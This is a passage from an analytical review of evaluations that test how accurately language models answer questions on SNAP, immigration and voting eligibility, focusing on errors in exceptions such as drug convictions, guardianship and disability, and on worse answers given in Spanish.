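Propel, a company that makes an app for SNAP recipients, ran another small test in the spring of 2025, before the budget law passed. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* reports how seven models scored on 25 questions, each worth four percentage points. Scores ranged from 48 percent for GPT-4o mini to 80 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Propel stresses that the ranking matters more than the absolute scores, which it expected to change as it added questions.

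Unlike Vals AI, Propel included drug convictions in its test. *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (Willison, 2025) shows one question, which asked whether someone with a drug felony conviction can be eligible for food stamps in Kentucky. The model had to answer YES, NO or REFUSE, and the reference answer was YES. Neither Propel nor Willison reports how each model did on this question, but Propel reports that "edge cases like drug felony eligibility in South Carolina tripped up several models".

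The Kentucky question is a weak test of the drug-felony rules because it asks only whether someone with a drug felony conviction *can* be eligible. Since only South Carolina had kept the lifetime ban, a model could get every other state right by always answering yes. If Propel worded its South Carolina question the same way and expected NO, a model that knew about the 1996 cut-off could be marked wrong for correctly answering YES. A better question would describe one person and include the facts that determine their eligibility.

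Propel's questions about savings are closer to a matched pair. A person who lost their job two months ago has $10,000 in the bank and asks whether they can get food stamps. The reference answer is NO in Texas, where all applicants face an asset limit, and YES in California, where most do not. Three OpenAI models failed the California question by answering wrongly or refusing. Gemini 2.5 Pro got California right but failed Texas. So at least four of the seven models failed one of the two questions, including one that tied for the best overall score. Two of the OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, passed the Texas question, but so would a model that always answered NO.

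This pair compares two states, not an ordinary applicant with an unusual one. The same design would work for comparing applicants with and without a conviction, or with different immigration statuses.

When Willison reran Propel's test, the five models not made by Google passed 78 of 125 questions, compared with 79 in Propel's published scores. The results were therefore easy to reproduce, at least over a short period. However, the software reported an overall pass rate of 44.57 percent, which looks much worse than the original, because it counted 50 errors as failures. These errors occurred because Willison had entered the key for Google's models under the wrong name, and a careless reader could have mistaken them for a failure of the models.

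Newer models probably do much better on some of these questions. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino tested about 45 models on the $10,000 question and reported a marked improvement. Guarino chose it partly because a wrong "no" could make an eligible person give up before speaking to a caseworker. But the test covered only one question about savings, and models may have improved less on subjects that testers and developers seldom check.

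A larger set of 770 difficult SNAP questions could support a better comparison. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) used them to study how a chatbot's accuracy affects caseworkers' accuracy. *SNAP scenarios* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues) offers 500 of the questions to researchers and government agencies and holds back the other 270 in case models have trained on the public ones. At least two quality-control auditors reviewed each answer, and each question has a topic label.

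Researchers could use these labels to compare disability or immigration questions with the rest. The data also mark which personal details can change without affecting the correct answer, so researchers could use them to test whether models treat askers differently. However, the questions are biased because the team generated them according to how often each type of error occurs in national data on the accuracy of SNAP benefit amounts. Questions about people who were wrongly turned away may therefore be scarce.

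### French work permits and American immigration law

Immigration tests should be better for finding edge cases, because immigration law treats people differently by nationality, job and family situation. *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) tested whether models could tell an employer which residence permit a foreign worker needs. It used 52 invented applicants, partly because real data are private and often include few people with rare permits. The models were two sizes of Qwen3.5, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

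Each model answered once from its training alone and once with retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages of law and official guidance and adds them to the prompt. Each answer had to give one of 16 permit types, the legal category within that type, whether the application was a renewal and whether the person needed a visa.

| Model | Permit type right, no retrieval | Permit type right, with retrieval | All fields right, no retrieval | All fields right, with retrieval |
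|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.8% | 57.7% | 9.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 34.6% |

With retrieval, the larger model got 39 of 52 permit types right, up from 26, but it got every field right for only 18 applicants, up from 13. A major reason was the visa field, which the model got right about 54 percent of the time without retrieval and 56 percent with it. Most of the remaining errors were missing visas. Abtout and colleagues caution that their prompt hadn't emphasised visas, so these errors aren't purely a failure of retrieval.

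The types of error are more relevant here than the scores. The models often confused permits under ordinary immigration law with the separate certificates that France issues to Algerians under a 1968 agreement. The smaller model defaulted more often to the most common permits for foreign workers, even when a more specific permit was correct. It sometimes recommended these permits to citizens of other EU countries, who don't need one. We would expect such errors if a model applied the default rule instead of an exception.

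Abtout and colleagues identified this pattern by reading the answers, and they don't report accuracy separately for rare and common permits. Their sample would make that comparison difficult. The one-year certificate for Algerians is an exception in law, but it was the second most common correct answer, because many foreign workers in France are Algerian and the sample reflects this.

The prompt also told the models to check free-movement rights for EU citizens first, and that Algerians are not eligible for the ordinary permits. Some models still got these points wrong. An employer who typed only the facts of a case would probably get worse advice, at least from models of this size.

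The way the reference answers were produced may have made the larger model look better than it was. Qwen3.5-27B with retrieval drafted them, and human annotators then checked and corrected the drafts. Abtout and colleagues found that the drafts had led some annotators to accept documents that the application did not require, and warn that the test may favour the model family that produced the drafts. Agreement among annotators on the permits was only moderate. For example, they repeatedly disagreed about whether a person should renew a permit or apply for a longer one, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible answers.

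*ImmigrationQA* (Shportun, 2026) contains 17,058 questions and answers on American immigration law, built from official guidance, regulations and other sources, mainly to train a small model. Shportun tested three models on 101 questions, with each answer scored from 0 to 3. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.85, the newly trained Llama 3.2 3B averaged 1.08, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.52, with a quarter of its answers fully correct. Claude's own score needs particular caution because Claude also wrote the questions and reference answers and graded all three models.

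Shportun breaks down the results for the two Llama models by subject, such as asylum or travel documents, with three to eight questions in each. This shows where training helped but doesn't compare unusual cases with ordinary ones. The data would allow a small comparison, because some answers, including those to 4 percent of the training questions, are labeled "exception". If the 993 questions that Shportun set aside for testing have the same mix, about 40 concern exceptions, but a sample of 101 would include only about four.

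One of Shportun's examples does resemble the fallback in the French test. Asked when US immigration regulations treat the Vietnam hostilities as having ended, the trained model gave the date most people would give, 30 April 1975, when Saigon fell. The regulations use 15 October 1978, and the difference can decide whether someone's military service counts towards citizenship. A single example from a very small model can't show how often this kind of error happens.

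*ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) uses language models to turn 12,375 decisions on appeals about employment-based immigration into structured records, such as which requirements the applicant met and whether the appeals office agreed with the original decision. Experts checked 500 of the records against the decisions and found them all correct and reasonable. This is evidence that models can extract facts from a written decision. No model had to advise an applicant, so the study does not measure errors in chatbot answers, whether on exceptions or on default rules.

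### Other benefits and the United Kingdom

The largest set of questions comes from Britain. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers from pages on gov.uk, the British government's website. The questions cover subjects such as benefits, immigration, tax and childcare. The team tested 11 models on some of them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's claims that the reference answer supports with a measure of whether the model made enough supported claims.

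Most answers scored high, but some scored very low. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.956 and a mean of 0.810. A model that scored 0.96 on 85 percent of the questions and zero on the rest would have about the same mean and nearly the same spread. All 11 models had a median above their mean, which Majithia and colleagues describe as a "long tail" of poor answers.

Edge cases could make up much of this tail, or the tail could be spread evenly over all kinds of questions. Majithia and colleagues don't report scores by subject or by type of user, although their data would allow it. Each question comes with an invented person's age, education, income and region, and the model that wrote the questions also had to mark those that concerned a vulnerable group. Comparing scores on the marked questions with scores on the others would be an easy first check.

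It would only be a first check, because the method is weakest where exceptions matter. The instructions for writing questions specified "definite information only", which probably removed many cases where the answer depends on further facts. Majithia and colleagues graded answers against generated reference answers rather than directly against gov.uk pages, because those pages often contain several conditions for different readers and a grading model might misapply them. But the model that wrote the reference answers had to interpret the same conditions, and human annotators reviewed a sample of only 100.

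The Open Data Institute, which led the work, gives an example of errors about an unusual family situation. Guardian's Allowance is a British benefit for people who bring up a child whose parents have died. An open model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly stated that the benefit was only for guardians of a child who had died, and that someone who receives other benefits for the child can't get it. Either mistake could lead an eligible person not to apply. The example shows that such errors occur, but not that they are more common than errors about ordinary child benefits.

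AARP, an organisation for older Americans, tested the Social Security Administration's automated phone service by calling it about 25 times. On some calls, the service failed to distinguish retirement benefits from Supplemental Security Income, a programme for older and disabled people with little money that has very different eligibility rules. This mistake could hurt disabled callers in particular, since they are more likely to need Supplemental Security Income. But the service also failed on basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and AARP describes the results as unscientific.

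Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o, now an old model, official policy documents from seven states and asked it questions about SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They concluded more generally that web-based chatbots had mixed results and often risked giving wrong information in a confident tone. Covering different programmes and states helps to find local errors, but it doesn't show whether a model makes more errors for unusual applicants than for ordinary ones.

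Other tests compare ways of asking. Kearney and colleagues compared askers using benefits questions that covered 50 programmes and included all the facts needed to decide eligibility. The questions therefore removed the difficulty of knowing which facts to mention, which people with unusual cases often face.

*The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) looks at an earlier step, the search for relevant passages about benefits. The search systems it tested, which match words in the query to words in the documents, did much worse on plain-language questions than on questions in the agencies' own terms, which shared 5.9 times as much vocabulary with the documents. Adding related terms to the query fixed part of the problem. The test doesn't compare edge cases with ordinary ones, but the problem could well be worse for edge cases because their official names are less familiar. Someone who asks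 about getting food stamps "with a drug charge from years ago" may not use the term in North Carolina's manual, "controlled substance felony".

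## What tests of voting questions have found: disability, guardianship and criminal convictions

Tests of voting questions address the four groups more directly than tests of benefits questions do. One test concerned only voters with disabilities and included questions about guardianship. Another included two questions about voting after a felony conviction. The rest covered questions most voters have, such as how to register or what identification to bring.

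### How states treat convictions and guardianship

States decide most questions about who may vote, so the correct answer for the same person can differ between states. In Nevada, people with a felony conviction regain the right to vote automatically when they leave prison, according to Angwin, Nelson and Palta's *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). Section 11.002 of the Texas Election Code lets someone with a felony conviction register only after they complete the whole sentence, including any parole or probation, or receive a pardon. A person on parole can therefore vote in Nevada but not in Texas. Maine and Vermont let people vote from prison.

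Guardianship rules vary at least as much. *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024) describes four approaches. Some states put no restriction on voters who have guardians. Some let a judge remove the right to vote case by case, and others remove it automatically but let a judge restore it. Seven states (Louisiana, Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee, Utah, Virginia and West Virginia) do not let people under guardianship vote at all. On this account, a person under guardianship cannot vote in Utah, but in New York it depends on whether a court has taken the right away.

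This summary doesn't hold for everyone. Under Virginia's code, a finding of incapacity ends the right to vote unless the court order provides otherwise, so some Virginians with guardians can vote. Legislatures and courts also change these rules often, and the list of seven states dates from 2024.

### The 2024 test of questions about voting with a disability

On 18 July 2024, Linzer and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, gave 77 prompts to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B. These models are now several generations old. Disability organisations had commented on the prompts in advance. Most prompts were written as if by a voter in a named place, such as a wheelchair user in Birmingham, Alabama, asking whether someone can bring a ballot to the car. Experts in elections and in disability and technology then reviewed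 the answers.

They found at least one flaw in 61 percent of the responses and incorrect information in 38 percent. A quarter of the responses could have discouraged or stopped someone from voting. The 61 percent figure is a poor measure of accuracy, because it also counts answers that were evasive, incomplete or far too long. Gemini, for example, gave no substantive answer 49 percent of the time but had the lowest rate of incorrect information, at 26 percent. The 38 percent figure covers errors that vary widely in seriousness, from a dead web link to a wrong registration deadline.

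Models sometimes gave the default rule where an exception applied. Most Americans can't return a ballot over the internet, but 13 states let some voters with disabilities do so. When asked whether any states allowed this, four of the models answered that none did. GPT-4 also told a Louisiana voter with a disability that the state doesn't send absentee ballots electronically, although it does for voters with disabilities.

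Models also made the opposite error, reporting exceptions to the ordinary rule that did not exist. Only 27 states and the District of Columbia required or allowed curbside voting, in which a voter casts a ballot outside the polling place, often from a car. GPT-4 listed all 50 states as doing so. Four models stated that curbside voting was legal in Alabama, which had banned it in 2021. A model that always assumed people must vote inside the polling place would have done better on the Alabama questions.

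The team's counts by topic allow a rough comparison of guardianship with other subjects.

| Topic | Responses | With incorrect information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absentee voting | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| Finding authoritative sources | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Internet voting | 74 | 30 | 41% |
| Guardianship | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Help with filling in or returning a ballot | 35 | 8 | 23% |
| The chatbots' own policies | 26 | 4 | 15% |
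| All topics, including polling-place access and curbside voting | 270 | 103 | 38% |

Linzer and colleagues call guardianship one of the more confusing areas of disability and voting law, yet the models made factual errors on it less often than on the average topic. Its concentration ratio within this test was about 0.66, the opposite of what we would expect if errors were concentrated on the hardest exceptions. But this result is based on four errors in 16 responses to only four questions. Even if each response had been to a different question, four errors would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 7 to 52 percent.

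Two of the four questions came from a guardian and two from a person under guardianship. The wording of the answers is more worrying than the count, because several models implied that people under guardianship always have the right to vote. GPT-4 advised a guardian to make sure the ward understood "they have the right to vote, regardless of their disability". Mixtral wrote that New York can't deny anyone the vote because of a disability. This is misleading, since a court order can take the vote away from someone who has a guardian because of a disability.

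GPT-4 made a different mistake when a New York guardian asked whether their 25-year-old son could vote. It confused the guardian with the son, answering that he could vote because being a guardian doesn't take away a person's right to vote.

Most of these answers give a false yes, which tells an ineligible person that they qualify. Someone whom a court has barred from voting may break the law by relying on such an answer. The grading scheme was not designed to catch that harm, because graders judged whether an answer could keep someone from exercising their right to vote, and a person barred by a court does not have that right. Graders found this risk in only one of the 16 guardianship responses, compared with 34 of the 74 on internet voting.

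The test also had no comparison group. Nearly all of its questions were about voting with a disability, so its 38 percent error rate doesn't show whether the same models would have done better on questions from voters without disabilities.

### Two questions about felony convictions

The closest thing to a comparison group comes from the test that Angwin and colleagues ran six months earlier as part of the AI Democracy Projects. Teams drawn from more than 40 election officials, AI experts and others rated five models' answers to 26 questions a voter might ask. A majority of the raters on each team judged half of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful.

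Both tests used software from the news outlet Proof News, and three of the models were the same or nearly so. Of those three, only GPT-4 did worse on July's disability questions than on January's mostly ordinary ones. Its error rate rose from 19 percent to 35 percent, while Mixtral's fell from over 60 percent to 43 percent and Llama 2's barely moved, from over 60 percent to 59 percent of the 22 questions it answered. If disability questions were consistently harder, we would expect all three models to have done worse on them.

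Differences between the tests could easily explain these changes. The January raters voted on whether an answer was misleading or untrue, while the July reviewers counted any false detail, even a minor one. The January test also included seven questions about where to vote in a particular zip code, which the models did especially poorly on.

Two of the January questions concerned voting rights after a felony conviction. The five models gave at most ten answers to them, and the overall results combine these with answers to the other questions. Even reported separately, ten answers to two questions would be too few to establish an error rate for people with convictions.

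In the test, a team asked GPT-4 how to register to vote in Nevada, without mentioning convictions. GPT-4 added that anyone with a felony conviction must first have their civil rights restored. This implies that people have to apply for restoration, but it happens automatically on release from prison. Someone who had been released could read that answer and not register.

GPT-4 also stated that people whom a court has found mentally incompetent can't vote in Nevada. The panel marked this as inaccurate because Nevada doesn't require voters to have a mental health assessment. But GPT-4 hadn't mentioned an assessment, and Nevada's constitution does bar these people from voting until they regain legal capacity. The panel therefore seems to have counted a roughly correct statement as an error, even though it included election officials. This suggests that error rates on guardianship questions may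 be less reliable than those on registration deadlines.

### Ordinary voters' questions in 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better on common questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports two rounds of testing on ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google search. In September and October 2025, researchers asked how to register in six states and when each state's primary and general elections were. They found factual errors in 6.9 percent of 216 Google answers and 8.2 percent of 281 ChatGPT answers. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 responses to a wider set of questions, mostly about three states, and found no factual errors.

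The improvement is probably real, but the two rounds are not directly comparable. The second round covered fewer states and more kinds of question. Google also changed its format partway through, replacing written answers to election questions with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contain little text that could include a false statement about voting.

An answer with no errors can leave out something the voter needs. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 88.9 percent of the time, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4 percent of its responses. Leaving out the website could matter more for someone in an unusual situation, because the site may explain an exception that the answer doesn't mention.

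None of the questions concerned convictions, guardianship or disability, so the perfect score is no evidence about those exceptions.

A later study found more errors. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

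The researchers concluded that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, that is about 2.6 times those two chatbots' share of the answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar answers when it compared that interface with the website.

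This finding would count against the idea that errors concentrate on particular topics only if the questions had included a fair number of exceptions, and Bot Mutiny's summary mentions no breakdown by the voter's situation. NPR's own test examined whether chatbots would recommend candidates to three invented voters, who differed in their politics and where they lived in New York but not in their legal situation.

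### Errors on conditional and recently changed rules

The best evidence about difficult rules comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. The study tested six models in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The models could search the web. For each of ten states, the team wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five questions built on false or disputed claims. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 responses.

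The grading was stricter than in the States United study. Before grading, the team wrote a full answer to each ordinary question, including deadlines, exceptions and likely changes in the law. An answer with no false statements still fell short if a voter who followed it might miss a deadline or lose their ballot. By this standard, 71 percent of the English answers were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, and 12 percent were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent accurate and complete, and Muse Spark did worst, with 61 percent.

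Four questions had far more errors than the rest. For each, seven to nine of the 12 answers (six models in two languages) were outdated or inaccurate.

- In Pennsylvania, models stated that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. A court had ruled in 2025 that this was not enough.
- In Arizona, they gave voters five business days after the election to fix a signature that didn't match. For 2026 the limit is five calendar days.
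- In Minnesota, they required the witness for an absentee ballot to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since 2024 any US citizen aged 18 or over can be a witness.
- In Ohio, they oversimplified the rules for people who had moved and missed the deadline to update their address, and sent some of them to the wrong polling place.

The published counts imply about 30 errors in the 48 answers to these four questions. All the ordinary questions, including these four, had roughly 270 errors in 1,800 answers. The four questions therefore account for about 11 percent of the errors, about four times their 2.7 percent share of the answers.

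This ratio exaggerates the effect, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose these questions after seeing that models did badly on them. The worst four questions on any test will have a ratio above 1, even if the errors fall at random. But with an average error rate of about 15 percent, random errors would be unlikely to produce four questions on which most answers were wrong. Three of the four also involve a recent change in the law, and the Ohio question depends on several conditions.

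The results by state fit the same pattern. Accuracy was lowest in Ohio, Arizona and North Carolina, which all combine layered, conditional rules with recent changes. In Ohio, 52 percent of answers were accurate and complete, and 28 percent were outdated or inaccurate. Models differed much more in some states than in others. No model scored above 70 percent in Arizona, but scores in North Carolina ranged from 27 to 87 percent. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that all the models lacked up-to-date information about Arizona, and that the wide range elsewhere reflects differences in ability.

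The team chose the ten states partly because their election rules had changed recently or were the subject of lawsuits, so the overall error rate is probably higher than it would be nationally. The team also collected only one answer to each question per model and language, and a second run could have given different results.

### A fallback rule that models often left out

A result from Utah shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot. If they forget, officials can still count the ballot in 2026 by checking the signature. When asked directly about this requirement, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers.

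Three other questions about voting by mail in Utah produced 36 answers. Only nine mentioned the number, and four of those also explained the signature check used as a fallback. That is 11 percent of the answers, compared with 83 percent for the direct question.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because there is less reason to explain what happens without the number in an answer that never mentions it. Among answers that did mention the number, the figure was 44 percent. The drop from 83 to 44 percent could be due to chance, because it compares only 12 answers with nine. But the 27 answers that left out the number were also inadequate for the voter, because Utah requires it.

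De la Fuente and colleagues saw the same tendency in other answers. Models seemed more accurate when a question named a requirement than when the requirement was one part of a broader question. If that holds for eligibility rules, people who already know about an exception will get better answers than people who don't. A woman on parole who asks "Can I vote on parole in Nevada?" has told the model which rule matters. If she asks only how to register, the model has to mention convictions without being asked about them and get the rule right, which GPT-4 failed to do in the January 2024 test.

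The ordinary questions in this test also don't mention a conviction, a guardian or a disability. The closest is from a Texas voter under 65 who can't vote in person. A complete answer has to mention disability, because it is one of the few grounds on which Texans under 65 can vote by mail. De la Fuente and colleagues give no separate result for this question, though it isn't among the four with the worst results.

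Their data could still support a better comparison than the published one. Seven of the 15 ordinary questions were the same in every state, apart from minor wording, and the other eight were specific to the state. The four questions with the worst results were all state-specific. Comparing the two sets would show whether models generally do worse on state-specific questions, although many of these, such as how to find a polling place in Colorado, are just as simple as the standard ones.

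### Worse answers in Spanish

The same study provides evidence that answers can depend on who is asking. When the team asked Spanish translations of the ordinary questions, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 to 55 percent, although the law was the same.

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. GPT-5.5 fell by 7 points to 82 percent, while DeepSeek fell to 40 percent and Muse Spark to 38 percent. The gap was widest in Minnesota, where accuracy fell from 77 percent in English to 50 percent in Spanish. When asked in Spanish the simple question of whether people can vote by mail, the models gave a complete and accurate answer 42 percent of the time, 35 points less than in English.

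About 64 percent of the overall decline came from incomplete or unclear answers. Spanish speakers more often received the correct main rule without the exceptions, deadlines or other details they needed to act on it. The rest of the decline came from outdated and inaccurate answers, which rose from 12 to 18 percent. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so the missing details weren't simply a result of shorter replies.

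The gap between English and Spanish answers varied with the type of question. It nearly disappeared on questions that contained false or disputed claims about elections, where models rejected the claims in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones.

An answer that gives the default rule but leaves out the exception will do the most harm to people who need the exception. If Spanish answers on guardianship or convictions lose details at the same rate, a Spanish speaker with a conviction could face both problems at once. None of these tests measured that combination, and the NaijaFacts results suggest that the two effects should not simply be added.

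### Why the results do not add up to a measured gap

Whether models make more errors on disability questions than on ordinary ones depends on which study supplies the ordinary questions. The 38 percent error rate on disability questions is 26 points higher than the 12 percent of English answers that de la Fuente and colleagues found outdated or inaccurate in 2026, but 13 points lower than the 51 percent that Angwin and colleagues found inaccurate in early 2024.

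Neither comparison measures the effect of disability. The one with 2026 is between old models and much newer ones that could search the web. The one with early 2024 involves similar models but different questions and raters. Even among recent tests of ordinary questions, error rates range from zero in States United's second round to 13.9 percent in the study NPR reported, so the choice of questions, chatbots and grading rules can shift the result by more than 10 points.

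The strongest evidence for a gap comes from comparing questions within the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, because the models, dates and grading rules were the same for every question. These comparisons support the claim that current models make more errors on rules that are conditional or have recently changed. Many rules about convictions and guardianship fit that description, so it is reasonable to expect more errors on them too. But the four questions that models answered worst affected voters who had moved house, forgotten to date an envelope or needed a witness, and those voters could belong to any group.

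The only direct results for people under guardianship are 16 answers from models that are now obsolete, and the error rate for those answers was below the test's average. Two questions from the same period concern people with convictions, but they give no usable error rate. Recent tests cover better models and far more answers, but none of their questions mention either group. Researchers could fill this gap with little work by adding one fact to an existing question, such as that the voter asking how to register in Texas is on parole.

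## Why unusual situations might draw more wrong answers

Without a measured gap in error rates, the best reasons to expect one come from how models go wrong in general. A model may have seen too little text about a rule, leave out its exception, rely on an outdated version, or make a mistake in a long chain of steps. It may also give some people worse answers than others. These causes need different remedies. Supplying the text of a rule should help a model that never learned it, but not one that misapplies the rule after reading it.

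### Too little text about the rule

A language model learns facts by adjusting its parameters to predict its training text. A fact that appears in thousands of documents shapes the parameters far more than one that appears in three. When a user asks about the rarer fact, the model still replies fluently, but it may substitute a similar, more common fact. For example, a model trained on little text about Missouri's rules on drug convictions might give the federal ban or a more populous state's rule instead.

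In the classic study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that models did better on factual questions when more training documents mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. *CoLoTa* (2025) notes that the team found evidence of a causal link as well as a correlation. As Li summarises in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Mallen and colleagues confirmed in 2023 that models were unreliable on less popular facts, and that retrieval worked for facts the models failed to recall.

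These early results all come from models that are now obsolete. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rarely mentioned facts, and they suggested retrieval as a more promising approach. Both predictions have proved fairly accurate.

Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest include naming the field and one real work of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91 percent of the variation. Among models of a given size, newer ones scored only 0.13 percentage points higher per month, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer training methods have made small models much better at reasoning, but apparently not at remembering obscure facts.

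Li's method probably exaggerates how closely accuracy tracks model size, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. Still, even the largest open model could not reliably answer the hardest questions about researchers.

A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models had encoded nearly all the facts in its test but often could not recall them. Letting a model reason before answering helped it recall many of these facts. Li's study used different facts, so the two findings are compatible. A model may never have stored a county's office procedures, but it may have stored South Carolina's lifetime ban and need only a better prompt to recall it.

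The link with rarity also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three groups by how many statements the public database Wikidata has about them. Llama 4 Scout recalled between 6 and 8 percent of the facts in every group. This is only weak evidence against the sparse-text explanation, since a model that recalls so little about well-known subjects has little room to do worse on obscure ones.

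Search helps models most with rare subjects, but they still do worse on those than on common ones. In *Think Before You Link* (2026), models had to match names to Wikipedia entries. Searching Wikipedia improved one small reasoning model's results by 3.8 percent overall and by 18.8 percent for the entities with the sparsest records. Failed searches caused 72 percent of the remaining errors. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) suggests one reason searches fail. Search systems that compare meanings rather than exact words learn mainly to find entities that were common in their training data, so a rare subject can be hard for a model both to recall and to look up. Both papers deal with named entities rather than legal rules. A caseworker manual may be easier to find because each state has only a few official sites.

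The larger problem with this explanation is that some exceptions are well documented. Journalists and advocates write a lot about South Carolina's drug ban because it is so harsh. A county's procedure for rescheduling an interview may affect far more people but appear on only one web page. The models Vals AI tested also scored about as well on topics with few questions as on topics with many. Sparse text should therefore cause errors on poorly documented rules, only some of which concern people in unusual situations.

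A tester could check for this cause by asking each question twice, once on its own and once with the relevant rule in the prompt. If the model answers correctly only when given the rule, it either never learned the rule or failed to recall it. A multiple-choice version would help to separate these possibilities, because a model may recognise a fact that it can't produce unaided. Comparing results for a large state and a small one with the same rule would then show whether the amount of training text matters.

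### Leaving out the exception

A model can also get the answer wrong when it has the full text of a rule. It may leave out an exception or attach it to the wrong clause. The fallback to common permits in the French immigration test could be an error of this kind, or it could equally come from having little text about the rarer permits.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, call this silent scope omission. They collected 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies, counting official translations separately. Models had to turn each provision into a tree showing which clause overrides which. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 for connecting the parts correctly when a provision had no exception, 0.18 when it had one layer of exceptions, and 0.07 when an exception had its own exception. Claude Opus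 4.5 fell from 0.24 to 0.17 and then 0.13. Among provisions of similar length, those with more layers of exceptions were still harder. Models usually found the relevant words but put them in the wrong place in the tree.

These scores are not error rates for legal answers, because a model that draws the tree badly may still answer a question correctly. The task is also very demanding, as the score of 0.22 on provisions without exceptions shows.

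A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to what a user would experience. Chen and colleagues gave two models questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, along with the text of the statute. On questions whose statute contained an exception, DeepSeek V3.2 got 28.1 percent right, and 25.7 percent on the subset where the answer depended on the exception. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 48.4 and 42.2 percent. These differences are small, and the team relied on another language model to pick out the questions in the subset.

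In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on eligibility decisions. They wrote the paper for Aethis, a company that makes a rule engine meant to replace models in these decisions, so they had an interest in finding errors. They gave each model the full rules and the facts about an applicant, then asked whether the applicant was eligible. Leading models got every case right on two real requirements for British citizenship, passing a test on life in the UK and proving knowledge of English. Both requirements have exemptions, but these are alternative ways to meet the requirement rather than exceptions to one another.

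The results were worse under an invented law about spacecraft crews, whose exceptions do override one another:

- Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- That exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got all 68 cases right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 62 and Claude Opus 4.6 got 61. Models most often failed the case of a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, who qualifies under the exemption in the last rule. Both Claude models answered "ineligible" every time, as if that exemption also required the person to be 60.

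SNAP's drug-felony rules, with their state opt-outs and modified bans, have a similar structure. All the errors in the March test were false noes, because the models missed exceptions that favoured the applicant. With the drug ban, errors could go either way, depending on which rule the model omits. A model that omits the ban would give a false yes to someone in South Carolina, while one that applies the ban but omits the opt-out would give a false no to someone in Virginia.

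This weakness may be fading in the strongest models. When Simpson and colleagues repeated the spacecraft test in April, with the same model name and prompt as before, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right. The newer Opus 4.7 got all 68, but Sonnet 4.6 dropped to 60. On 20 insurance cases written to be harder, three of the four model set-ups got the same one wrong, this time by incorrectly answering yes.

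Telling a model to look out for exceptions does not reliably fix the problem. On the spacecraft cases, a prompt that stressed checking each exemption separately cut the number of wrong "no" answers from seven to four but introduced 20 wrong "yes" answers, so accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent.

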